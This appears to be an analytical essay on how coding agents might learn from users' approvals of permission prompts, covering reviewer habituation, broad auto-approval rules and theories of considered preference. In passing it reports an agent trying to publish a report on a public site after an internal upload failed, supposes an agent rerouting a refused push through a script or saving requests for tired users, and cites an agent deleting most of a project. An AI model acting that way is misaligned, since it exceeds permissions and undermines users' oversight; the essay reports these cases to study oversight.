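A user who has worked with an agent for months may approve more of its actions because it has proved reliable, or because she has stopped looking closely. The difference matters a great deal for a system that learns from her answers, because it has reason to ask her less often in the first case but to distrust her answers in the second.

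An approval rate is a mixture. Let *q* be the share of requests that are good, *α* the share of good requests that she approves and *β* the share of bad ones. She approves

*A* = *qα* + (1 − *q*)*β*

of all requests. In the hypothetical cases below, she starts with an approval rate of 87.5%, which then rises to about 91% for three different reasons.

| | Good requests (*q*) | Good ones approved (*α*) | Bad ones approved (*β*) | Approval rate (*A*) | Bad requests approved, per 1,000 |
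|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 20 |
| The agent improves | 95% | 95% | 20% | 91.3% | 10 |
| She learns which requests are harmless | 90% | 99% | 20% | 91.1% | 20 |
| She stops reading closely | 90% | 95% | 57% | 91.2% | 57 |

The approval rates are almost identical, but in the last case she approves nearly six times as many bad requests as in the second.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a trend among people who review agent-written code for public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. An agent submits a pull request, or set of proposed changes, and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or leaves comments. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 reviewers, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

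The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals rose less between the first and second half of each reviewer's own reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change.

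Approval of agents' pull requests rose while approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise. Reviewers began treating agents differently, or the agents began sending them different work.

The obvious rival explanation is that the code improved, since the main agents in the study all received updates during 2025. Anthropic's study of autonomy also supports this explanation. It found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's employees doubled, while the employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If agents made fewer mistakes, reviewers were right to approve more.

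Yu and colleagues have two replies. Pull requests did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't just getting easier ones. And in a statistical model fitted to each reviewer, the number of reviews they had done so far predicted approval better than the date did. If updates to the agents were responsible, the date should have been the better predictor.

The second reply is less decisive than it seems. Each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate, especially when half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. Experience could also improve the code under review. A reviewer who has worked with an agent for months may have learned which tasks to give it and how to word them, and would then receive better pull requests than a newcomer on the same day.

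The fall in comments carries most of the argument for habituation. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and Yu and colleagues reason that a reviewer who had simply come to trust the agent would keep inspecting its work as closely as before. But people comment mainly when they find something wrong. Suppose that reviewers never comment when they approve. To produce the first group's average of 1.01, the other 72.1% of reviews must have contained 1.01 / 0.721 = 1.40 comments each. If approvals then rise to 42.4% and the remaining reviews are exactly as thorough as before, the average becomes

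0.576 × 1.40 = 0.81

This is nearly all of the observed drop to 0.79. The real effect must be smaller, because reviewers sometimes comment on code they approve. It is still large enough that fewer comments are poor evidence that reviewers read less.

Reviewers' typical response time also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That includes the time a pull request waited in the queue, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reviewing it. Yu and colleagues think that growing workloads and habituation together fit the evidence best, but acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. If reviewers did stop reading, more faults should have slipped through in later approvals, but nobody has checked whether this happened.

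Even the most experienced reviewers in this study approved fewer than half of the pull requests they saw, far below 97%. Reviewing finished work for a public project also differs from answering a prompt in the middle of one's own work. The study makes it plausible that people approve a larger share of prompts as they gain experience, but it can't be used to estimate a rate.

### Experienced users and interruptions

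Claude Code's users change how they supervise the agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

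Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. This interpretation would count against the view that experience makes people careless, and it is consistent with users trusting the agent.

Other explanations are also possible, and Anthropic gives some of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from a person. Everyone started with manual approval, so part of the shift may just be people finding the setting they would have preferred from the beginning. People who stay for 750 sessions are probably also more satisfied with the agent than those who quit after 20.

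People can interrupt a turn without having caught a mistake. Anthropic had a model classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users had already got what they needed. A turn without approvals may also contain many more actions than a turn with approvals, so interruptions per action could fall while interruptions per turn rise.

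Even if Anthropic is right about the interruptions, they are a problem for anyone learning from an approval record. A developer who used to refuse a bad command may now let the agent start running it and then interrupt. She disapproves as much as before, but a record of prompts and answers doesn't include her objection.

### Users who stop being asked

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. The rules were mostly very broad: 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed everything in a programming language, with rules such as `python:*`. A Python program can do nearly anything its user can, so a rule like that allows almost as much as one allowing any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

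Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

The 97% covers only the prompts that still appeared after users made these choices. The people most willing to approve everything are the most likely to have stopped receiving prompts, and users who write rules for routine commands remove their easiest approvals from the count. Both effects should lower the approval rate among the remaining prompts, so users would probably have approved more than 97% if prompts had appeared for every action.

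A broad approval rule shows fairly clearly that the user wants fewer interruptions, but it is a poor guide to which actions she wants the agent to take. Someone who writes `python:*` after the tenth prompt about her test script is probably thinking only of that script, but the rule authorises every Python program the agent may ever write.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO" is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts. Of the reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet caused any damage.

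The researchers traced 105 of the 290 reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt didn't show the user what the action would do. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

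We can't estimate from these reports how often approvals go wrong, because people post about disasters and not about uneventful sessions. Users weren't the most common cause. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and faults in the software that runs the agent's commands and controls when users are asked for approval contributed to 218.

Inattentive clicking seems to be only part of the problem. Automatic approval turns up more than twice as often as uninformative prompts, and it leaves no answers from the user to learn from. If a user approves 50 prompts without reading them and then turns prompts off, her record ends with those 50 approvals and doesn't include anything the agent destroys afterwards.

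## Can inattention be corrected for in the record?

A user's approval is good evidence that she wants the action if she reads every prompt, but no evidence if she never reads them. Most people probably read some of their prompts, so a designer could try to estimate how often a user reads them and discount her approvals accordingly.

### What one answer is worth

In the simplest model, the user reads a prompt with probability *a*. If she reads it, she approves an action she wants and denies one she doesn't. If she doesn't read it, she approves. (An action is "wanted" here if she would approve it on reflection.) She therefore approves every wanted action, but approves an unwanted one only when she isn't reading:

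P(approve | wanted) = *a* + (1 − *a*) = 1

P(approve | unwanted) = 1 − *a*

If a user reads a fraction *a* of her prompts, an approval is 1/(1 − *a*) times as likely when she wants the action as when she doesn't. That ratio is 2 to 1 if she reads half of her prompts and about 1.1 to 1 if she reads a tenth.

In this model, a denial proves that the user didn't want the action. Real users sometimes deny things they want, if only by misclicking, so we'll assume they approve 99% of wanted actions. For unwanted actions, we can use the results from Anthropic's paid testers, who refused a planted dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

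| | Early in a session | After 50 or more prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a wanted action (assumed) | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of approving an unwanted action | 83% | 95% |
| An approval favours "wanted" by | 0.99 / 0.83 = 1.19 to 1 | 0.99 / 0.95 = 1.04 to 1 |
| A denial favours "unwanted" by | 0.17 / 0.01 = 17 to 1 | 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 to 1 |

To apply Bayes' rule, we take the odds we would have given before seeing the answer and multiply or divide them by these ratios. Suppose an agent starts out 80% sure that the user wants an action, which is odds of 4 to 1. If she answers late in a session, the odds become

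approval: 4 × 1.04 = 4.17, or 81%

denial: 4 / 5 = 0.8, or 44%

Early in a session, an approval would raise the agent's 80% estimate to 83% and a denial would lower it to 19%, so the agent learns much more from a denial. A late approval leaves the estimate almost unchanged, which means the accuracy of the final estimate depends far more on the initial one than on the user's approval.

The figures for denials depend heavily on the assumed 1%. If users deny 3% of the actions they want, a late denial favours "unwanted" by only 1.7 to 1, and the 80% falls to 71% instead of 44%. The figures for approvals hardly change. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who had no other task to distract them, approved 92% of safe requests and 55% of unsafe ones. An approval from them therefore favoured "safe" by 1.7 to 1, and a denial favoured "unsafe" by 5.6 to 1.

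An average catch rate can also mislead when applied to one person. Testers as a group would catch 17% of dangerous commands if each caught about one in six, but also if about one tester in six caught everything and the rest caught nothing. Then an approval from a careful tester would be nearly conclusive, while an approval from anyone else would provide no evidence. A designer therefore needs to know how often the particular user reads commands before approving them.

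### Ten approvals in a row

Suppose an agent makes ten similar requests early in a session, and the user wants either all of them or none. If she decides separately each time whether to read the request, ten approvals multiply the odds that she wants them by about 5.8 (1.19 to the tenth power). The agent's confidence that she wants them would rise from 80% to 96%.

But someone who isn't reading at four o'clock is probably still not reading at five past. Suppose that she reads either all ten prompts or none. If she doesn't want the actions, she approves all ten only because she isn't reading, and that one fact explains the tenth approval as easily as the first. Ten approvals then favour "wanted" by 1.19 to 1, the same as a single approval, and the agent's confidence should rise only to 83%. (This assumes that she is equally likely to misclick whether or not she is reading.)

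The number of separate spells of attention therefore matters more than the number of approvals. The developer with 400 prompts approved all 300 of her file reads and test runs over ten working days. At the testers' late rate, those approvals favour "wanted" by more than 200,000 to 1 if she decided afresh each time whether to read. If her attention was fixed for each whole day, they favour it by about 1.5 to 1. The true odds are presumably between these, but her clicks don't show how long each spell lasted.

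### The twenty pushes

The developer refused two of her 20 pushes, both early in the day. If her pushes were spread evenly over 40 prompts a day, five of the 20 were among each day's first ten prompts, and she refused two of those five and none of the other 15.

Leaving misclicks aside, her refusals show only the product *a* × *b*, where *b* is the share of pushes she would refuse on reflection. As with Claude Code's 97% approval rate, we can't work out *b* from that figure alone, so the best estimate depends on what we assume about her reading.

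| Assumption | Pushes she would refuse on reflection |
|---|---|
| She reads every prompt | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| She reads the first ten prompts each day and none after that | 2 of 5, or 40% |
| She catches as few as the testers did | 100% |

The last estimate looks absurd, but it follows from the testers' rates. If she didn't want any of the pushes, we would expect her to refuse

5 × 0.17 + 15 × 0.05 = 1.6

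of them. She refused two, so even the most extreme value of *b* doesn't predict too many refusals. She is probably more careful with her own code than the testers were with a research vendor's. That is a guess about her, however, and we can't get it from the record.

### Users with identical records

A longer record would not correct for inattention. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the ways they fail to act on it.

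They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores actions by how much she wants them, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

*p*(*R*) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help.

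Suppose three developers have each approved every push.

| Developer | Does she want the pushes? | How she answers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | Reads each prompt and approves what she wants |
| Careless | No | Approves without reading |
| Perverse | No | Reads each prompt and approves what she doesn't want |

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach on explanations of a person's behaviour, measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that would produce each explanation. Three of the shortest explanations are useless: the person wants exactly what she does, she wants nothing and behaves this way anyway, or she wants the opposite of everything she does. Each takes little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it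 operates, so they argue, without a full proof, that it would be considerably longer. Reversing both her wants and how she acts on them in a realistic explanation also produces another of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite.

A wrong choice could have serious consequences. Regret measures how far an outcome falls short of the best possible one. If an agent knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

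Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. People make such assumptions all the time when they judge one another's mistakes.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because hardly anyone approves exactly what she dislikes, and a designer can safely ignore the perverse developer who does. But ruling her out doesn't help distinguish careful developers from careless ones, who are common. The inattention model already makes the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann require. It assumes that people who read a request answer according to their preferences, and that people who don't read it approve.

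Their example of a poker player suggests what sort of evidence could help. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. Her call fits both explanations, but we could tell them apart by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, or by looking at how she reached her decision. A planted test prompt resembles the first method, and a record of how long a user took to answer resembles the second.

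### Assuming how people go wrong

Modest assumptions about people's mistakes can sometimes reveal a preference that their choices hide. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who eats at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian café once. Counting visits suggests that she prefers donuts, but she took a longer route to the café that avoided the donut store.

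Their model represents temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay before she receives it and *k* is how impatient she is, so a donut close at hand can outweigh a better meal further away. The model also allows for false beliefs, random error and people who foresee their own weakness. Inferring all of these together with her preferences gives a 59% chance that she prefers the café. Under a model without temptation, the inference is that she prefers donuts and that the detour was an accident.

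A developer could leave similar evidence. Suppose she approves every push the agent requests in the afternoon, but one morning writes a rule that blocks pushes for the rest of the day. The rule suggests that she expects to approve some pushes she doesn't want, even though her approvals alone make it seem that she wants them all.

Even in the restaurant example, 59% is far from certain, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often fit several explanations. They checked their model against the judgment of 50 people, and 54% agreed that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so that could be an even split. Such a model can also correct only for the mistakes its designer thought to include.

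Economists have applied a model similar to the inattention model to insurance. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) assume that a customer is either "asleep" and keeps her current plan, or awake and compares all the plans. More than 90% of people in the American prescription drug programme they studied kept the same plan. Some may have been asleep, while others may have found it too much trouble to get used to a new one.

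Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a way to tell inattention from preference. Customers who are paying attention should respond equally to a $100 rise in the price of their own plan and a $100 cut in the price of every other plan. Inattentive customers don't notice the other plans' prices, but a rise in their own may get their attention. The gap between the two responses therefore shows how much the price rise changed people's attention. In a laboratory test, they knew which of ten goods each participant could choose from, and their method recovered from the choices alone how often each good had been available.

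Estimating how many customers are paying attention, and not just how that number changes, requires assuming that everyone would start paying attention if their current plan became bad enough. Approving a permission prompt is the equivalent of keeping the plan. A clearly dangerous command is about the worst thing a user can approve, yet five in six testers approved one even early in a session, so the assumption looks false for permission prompts.

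The method also requires that hidden influences on attention be unrelated to hidden influences on what people want. A release deadline violates this requirement because it makes a developer more eager to push her code and less likely to read the prompt.

### How long she took to answer

Response times could replace some of these assumptions. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, study people whose choices vary because the value they place on an option fluctuates. Even a majority of approvals doesn't show that such a person is in favour overall. Suppose a developer mildly likes six pushes in ten, each worth 1 to her, and strongly dislikes the other four, each worth −5. She approves 60% of them, but their average value to her is

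0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

People generally decide faster when one option is much better than the other. If the developer reads her prompts, her strong dislikes should therefore produce quick denials. Let *p* be the share of pushes she approves, and let *F*ₐ(*t*) and *F*ᵈ(*t*) be the shares of her approvals and denials that she gives within *t* seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she is in favour on average, whatever the pattern of fluctuations, if

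*F*ᵈ(*t*) ≤ *p* / (1 − *p*) × *F*ₐ(*t*) for every *t*

In other words, whatever time limit we set, she must have given at least as many approvals as denials within it.

A user who approves requests without reading them can easily pass this test. If the developer approved 18 pushes in under a second each and took 20 seconds over each of her two refusals, the test would count her as clearly in favour of pushes. The method treats a fast answer as a sign of an easy choice, but she answered fast because she hadn't read the requests.

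A designer could use response times to discard approvals that came too quickly for the user to have read the prompt. Half a second is not enough to take in an unfamiliar command, but it may be enough for `npm test`, which a developer recognises at a glance. A slow approval isn't necessarily careful either, since the user may have been away from the screen. A designer can therefore use response times to rule out some approvals of unfamiliar requests, but not to confirm that the user paid attention to the rest.

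### Testing whether she reads

Planted test prompts measure attention more directly. Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known errors into an agent's output and treating any that a user misses as evidence that her judgment has deteriorated. A designer could estimate *a* from the share she catches.

Planted requests can measure a user's past inattention only if she responds to them as she would to real unwanted ones. If the planted requests are glaring, such as a command to delete everything, she will catch them more often than the subtle leaks that matter. If she learns she is being tested, she may start reading more closely. That would make her safer, but her new catch rate wouldn't apply to approvals she gave before. Frequent tests also make bad requests more common, and people are better at spotting things that appear often.

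A small number of planted prompts also gives an imprecise estimate. If she catches one of 20, her catch rate is probably between 0.1% and 25%. Narrowing that range takes many more tests, and her attention may change in the meantime.

### What she does afterwards

A developer who approves a push and undoes it an hour later has given some evidence that she didn't want it. If she leaves it alone, that is evidence too. Suppose she would notice and undo half of all unwanted pushes and would never undo one she wanted. Leaving a push in place then favours "wanted" by 2 to 1, much more than the 1.04 to 1 from a late approval. Together they raise the agent's 80% to

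4 × 1.04 × 2 = 8.3 to 1, or 89%

Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners often review an agent's work after it has finished, so this evidence may be fairly easy to collect.

Using later reversals to identify mistaken approvals depends on the user noticing the problem and being able to fix it. If a push leaks a password to a public site, she may never find out, and undoing the push wouldn't make the password secret again. A reversal can also reflect something she learned later. If a test fails overnight and she withdraws the code in the morning, her approval may have been sensible when she gave it. Mistaken denials are harder to detect because the denied actions never ran, but the agent might learn that a denial was a mistake if she then makes the same push by hand.

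### Comparing early and late answers

A prompt's position in the session helps show whether the user's attention changed. The developer refused 40% of early pushes and no later ones, which suggests that she stopped reading, unless her riskiest pushes come in the morning.

But even a much larger sample would not show how carefully she read in the morning. She might have read every prompt and disliked 40% of the pushes, or read half of them and disliked 80%.

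If a system treats all approvals alike, it can collect more of them by asking when people are least attentive. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an advertising system may similarly show people manipulative adverts and then infer from their purchases that they really like the product. Giving late approvals less weight would reduce the agent's incentive to save its requests for the end of the day.

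### Answers that survive a change of frame

A frame is a feature of a choice, such as which option people get if they do nothing, that affects their answers but not what they want. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) infer preferences from people whose choices don't depend on the frame.

Their main example is an American company that changed how employees joined its pension plan. When employees had to sign up, 49.1% took part. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, 85.9% did. People who signed up under the old system chose against its default, and so did the 14.1% who opted out of the new one. If the employees hired before and after the change were alike, about

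49.1% + 14.1% = 63.2%

would have made the same choice under either system, and 49.1 / 63.2 = 77.7% of them preferred the plan.

The other 36.8% kept whichever default they were given, so their choices don't show what they wanted. Goldin and Reck estimate that 78% of them preferred the plan if their preferences resembled everyone else's. The estimate falls to 71% after adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, and to 56% if people ignored the default only when they had enough at stake.

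A designer could randomly preselect "yes" on half of a user's push prompts and "no" on the other half, so that pressing Enter approves some pushes and denies others. Suppose the user approves 90% of pushes when "yes" is preselected and 60% when "no" is. Then she would approve 60% of pushes and deny 10% whichever answer was preselected, and she wants 60 / 70 = 86% of the pushes in those two groups. Her answer on the other 30% depends on the preselection, and the method doesn't show which of those she wants. Without further assumptions, the share she wants overall could be anything from 60% to 90%.

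Goldin and Reck need four assumptions. The frame must not affect what people want, and the people or requests under each frame must be comparable. There must be nobody who chooses the opposite of the default just because it is the default. Anyone who would give the same answer under both frames must prefer that answer.

The last assumption is the weakest for approvals. A user who presses Enter without reading will follow the frame, so the method correctly sets her answers aside. But a user who clicks the word "yes" without reading will approve every push under both frames, and the method will count her as firmly wanting them all. A designer can't choose a useful frame without knowing what the user does when she isn't reading.

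### When the record stops

All these corrections need users to keep answering prompts. Users stop answering when they click "don't ask again" or turn prompts off, as most Claude Code users have at some point. Statisticians call a record that stops this way censored, because observation ends while the behaviour being studied continues.

Suppose a developer reads every prompt and would refuse one push in 20. She has a 60% chance of approving all of her first ten. If she then clicks "don't ask again", her record shows ten approvals and no refusals. If the program also logs every automatic push as "approved", the number of approvals in her record will keep rising even though she no longer reviews the pushes.

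Methods for censored data usually assume that people leave the record for reasons unrelated to what the researcher is measuring. Here the reasons are closely related to it. Some users turn off approval prompts because they trust the agent, while *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that others do so because there are too many prompts. A user who is tired of prompts may well have been approving them without reading for some time.

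Pooling many users' records creates the opposite bias. Imagine 50 careful developers who each answer 100 prompts and refuse ten of them, and 50 impatient developers who each approve ten prompts and then turn prompts off. The careful group supplies 5,000 of the 5,500 answers. A system that uses other people's records to fill gaps in one person's will therefore learn mainly from users who still wanted to be asked.

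Claude Code's auto mode changes which prompts people see. It returns to manual approval if its reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The prompts that follow come from unusually troublesome sessions, so a user's answers to them aren't comparable with their older approvals of routine commands. Auto mode also suspends saved rules as broad as `python:*` while it is on, because they would let commands skip the review. Anthropic therefore already chooses not to rely on some recorded approvals.

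### What a denial refuses

In the inattention model, denials carry most of the information, but they are ambiguous. A developer who refuses a push may object to the code, the timing or the branch, or to agents pushing at all. The destination can also matter, since, as Anthropic points out, the same push may be routine in a team's private repository and a leak in a public one. If the record contains only "push: denied", the agent can't tell what to avoid next time.

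Suppose the agent was 80% sure that she would want its next push, and let *w* be the chance that her refusal ruled out pushes altogether. If it didn't, the refusal shows nothing about the next push. The agent's estimate should then be

0.8 × (1 − *w*)

This is 72% if *w* is 0.1, and 8% if *w* is 0.9. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. That would supply the value of *w*, but users would have to answer an extra question whenever they say no.

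An agent that can't get permission may also try another way. In a case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. Nobody had refused the original upload, but an agent could respond to a refusal in the same way, and the alternative may be worse than what the user turned down.

The alternative may also be the same action in a different form. Suppose a developer refuses `git push`, and the agent then asks to run `finish.sh`, a script that performs the push. If she approves it without opening the script, her record will show that she objects to pushes but is willing to run scripts.

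## Which of a user's conflicting judgments should count?

The developer with 400 prompts never answered the same prompt twice, so her early refusals and later approvals may reflect differences in the code. Suppose instead that she reads a request to push to the shared branch at nine in the morning and refuses it. At ten that night, the agent requests the same push, with the same code and the same colleagues using the branch, and she approves it. Someone has to say which answer is correct before an agent can correct for her inattention.

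The hour at which she answered doesn't matter in itself. Most people would pick the morning answer because she was rested and read the prompt, but she might have refused at nine because she was nervous about a meeting, and approved at ten after thinking it over.

### Judgments made under good conditions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed testing moral principles against people's considered judgments. He left out judgments that a person makes hesitantly, when she is upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain from the answer.

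Rawls's conditions favour the morning answer if the developer was calm at nine and just wanted to go to bed at ten. But the rule about personal gain doesn't suit permissions, because Rawls was writing about justice, where a personal stake can bias people. A developer deciding what happens on her own computer is supposed to consult her own interests, including sleep. A designer who borrows Rawls's test should therefore exclude judgments made in haste or confusion but keep those in which the user has a personal stake.

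Rawls also treated considered judgments as open to revision. A person compares them with general principles and revises whichever she finds less convincing, until they fit together. The developer might reach a judgment this way that neither of her clicks expressed. She might decide that nothing should reach the shared branch before the tests pass, then realise that this would delay harmless documentation fixes and make an exception for them.

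### The advice of a better-informed self

Philosophers who define a good life by what a person wants have to explain how people can want things that are bad for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. On full-information accounts, what is good for her therefore depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Richard Brandt (1979) counted the desires that a person would keep after repeatedly and vividly considering the facts. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a person's fully informed self would want their actual self to want.

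Railton's extra step matters for permissions. A developer who knew what every script did wouldn't need permission prompts, but she would probably advise her actual self, who doesn't know, to keep them.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare whole lives, the informed self would need to know what living each one is like. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways she might find out. If she lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would change how she responded to the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next, her verdicts might conflict, and it is unclear how she should combine them.

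The objection matters less when the developer is deciding whether to allow a single push. She needs to know what the code does and who relies on the branch, and neither takes a lifetime to learn. The objection is more serious if she is deciding how much of her working life to hand over to agents.

Connie Rosati (1995) questioned the informed self's authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. For example, a developer who had vividly absorbed every known attack on software might never let an agent work on her code again, and the actual developer could fairly ask why she should obey someone so unlike her. Beaulieu defends the full-information account in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting a person's ideals about who to be among her existing motives.

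David Enoch (2005), quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, asks why anyone should idealise preferences. A watch needs a good battery because it is supposed to track the time. If its reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, an alert answer is better than a sleepy one when there is something to get right. A push either contains a password or doesn't, and the developer is more likely to spot one when she is alert. But how much risk she should accept to get to bed earlier may have no correct answer that alertness would help her find.

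### Setting aside mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to evaluate options using only people's choices, without asking what they really want. They separate the options, *X*, from the "ancillary conditions", *d*, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect how an outside adviser evaluates the options. The time of the choice can be one of them. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options that a person is willing to choose. Then *x* is unambiguously better for her than *y* if she never chooses *y* when she could have *x*:

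*x* ≻ *y* if and only if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any *d* and any *X* that contains both

The developer could push or not push at both nine and ten. She chose each option once, so neither is unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel would not rank the options unless they had evidence against one of the choices.

Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice mainly when there is evidence that a person misunderstood her options, perhaps because she wasn't paying attention or wrongly predicted the consequences. For example, some American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. These visitors don't want to be hit, so Bernheim and Rangel would disregard that choice and look at what they do when they are watching the traffic.

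If the developer approved the push at night without noticing which branch it would change, only her refusal counts. But if she read and understood the prompt and approved because she wanted to go to bed, this test gives no reason to discard her answer. Before discarding her approval, a designer therefore needs evidence that she didn't take in the request, and her tiredness alone isn't enough.

A simpler method is to follow the developer's usual answer, which was yes for 18 of her 20 pushes. Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons to distrust such counts. First, the result depends on what we count, and an agent that makes most of its requests late in the day will collect mostly late answers. Second, people may decide best under unusual conditions. If the developer reads carefully only at the start of the day, her refusals are rare because she seldom reads carefully.

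She also can't settle the conflict just by choosing which of her judgments should count. She might write a rule at nine in the morning telling the agent to ignore anything she approves after eight at night, or click "don't ask again" at ten at night, but each would be another morning or night choice. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choosing between these two would raise the same question again, with no logical stopping point.

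### When choices and interests part

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) identifies five circumstances in which people's choices are likely to depart from their interests, and an approval prompt can involve all five.

| Circumstance | How it can arise with an approval prompt |
|---|---|
| Passive choice | The user presses Enter and accepts the preselected answer |
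| Complexity | The command runs a long script |
| Limited experience | She has never had a serious accident with an agent |
| Marketing by others | The agent's description makes its own plan sound good |
| Consequences spread over time | Approving clears the prompt now, and any trouble comes later |

The last of these could explain the developer's reversal even if she understood the push perfectly. Beshears and colleagues give an example in which a person pays a cost of 4 to gain a benefit of 6 one period later, and gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. Suppose the cost is the effort of checking a push at night, and the benefit is avoiding trouble the next day. In the morning, both are still in the future, so checking that night's push is worth

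½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1

At night she has to make the effort immediately, so its value becomes

½ × 6 − 4 = −1

In the morning she wants to check the push, but at night she would rather not. Beshears and colleagues say her choices can't show which attitude should prevail, and that we need a further assumption about how much weight the future deserves.

Beshears and colleagues suggest several other sources of evidence, including what people say about their own choices. At one company, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of that group planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues don't take such statements at face value, but they think it would be strange to ignore them.

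They also give more weight to experienced people's choices. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, because people learn to avoid the fees by paying them. By that reasoning, a developer's thousandth approval should count for more than her tenth, but research on habituation suggests the opposite. A late fee appears on the next statement, whereas a developer who approves a bad push may never hear about it, so she can gain a lot of experience without learning anything.

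All these methods let someone else decide which of the developer's answers to believe, so they can be criticized as paternalistic. Beshears and colleagues prefer advice that the person is free to ignore, like a doctor's, and would offer it only when the different kinds of evidence agree. An agent can advise the developer by reminding her at night that she refused this push in the morning and asking whether she has changed her mind. It would be overruling her if it ignored her approval because she is probably tired.

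### Is there a settled preference underneath?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject the idea that removing a person's errors will uncover what she really wants. They argue that this idea treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology explains the errors, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would form complete and consistent preferences.

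One of their examples closely resembles the developer's reversal. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), workers chose snacks to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they decided in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices look inconsistent. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether choosing the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the mistake.

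Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy and enjoyable each option is, but he may still find that neither is better overall. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one at the front. Joe's choices could therefore still depend on the display even if all his errors were removed.

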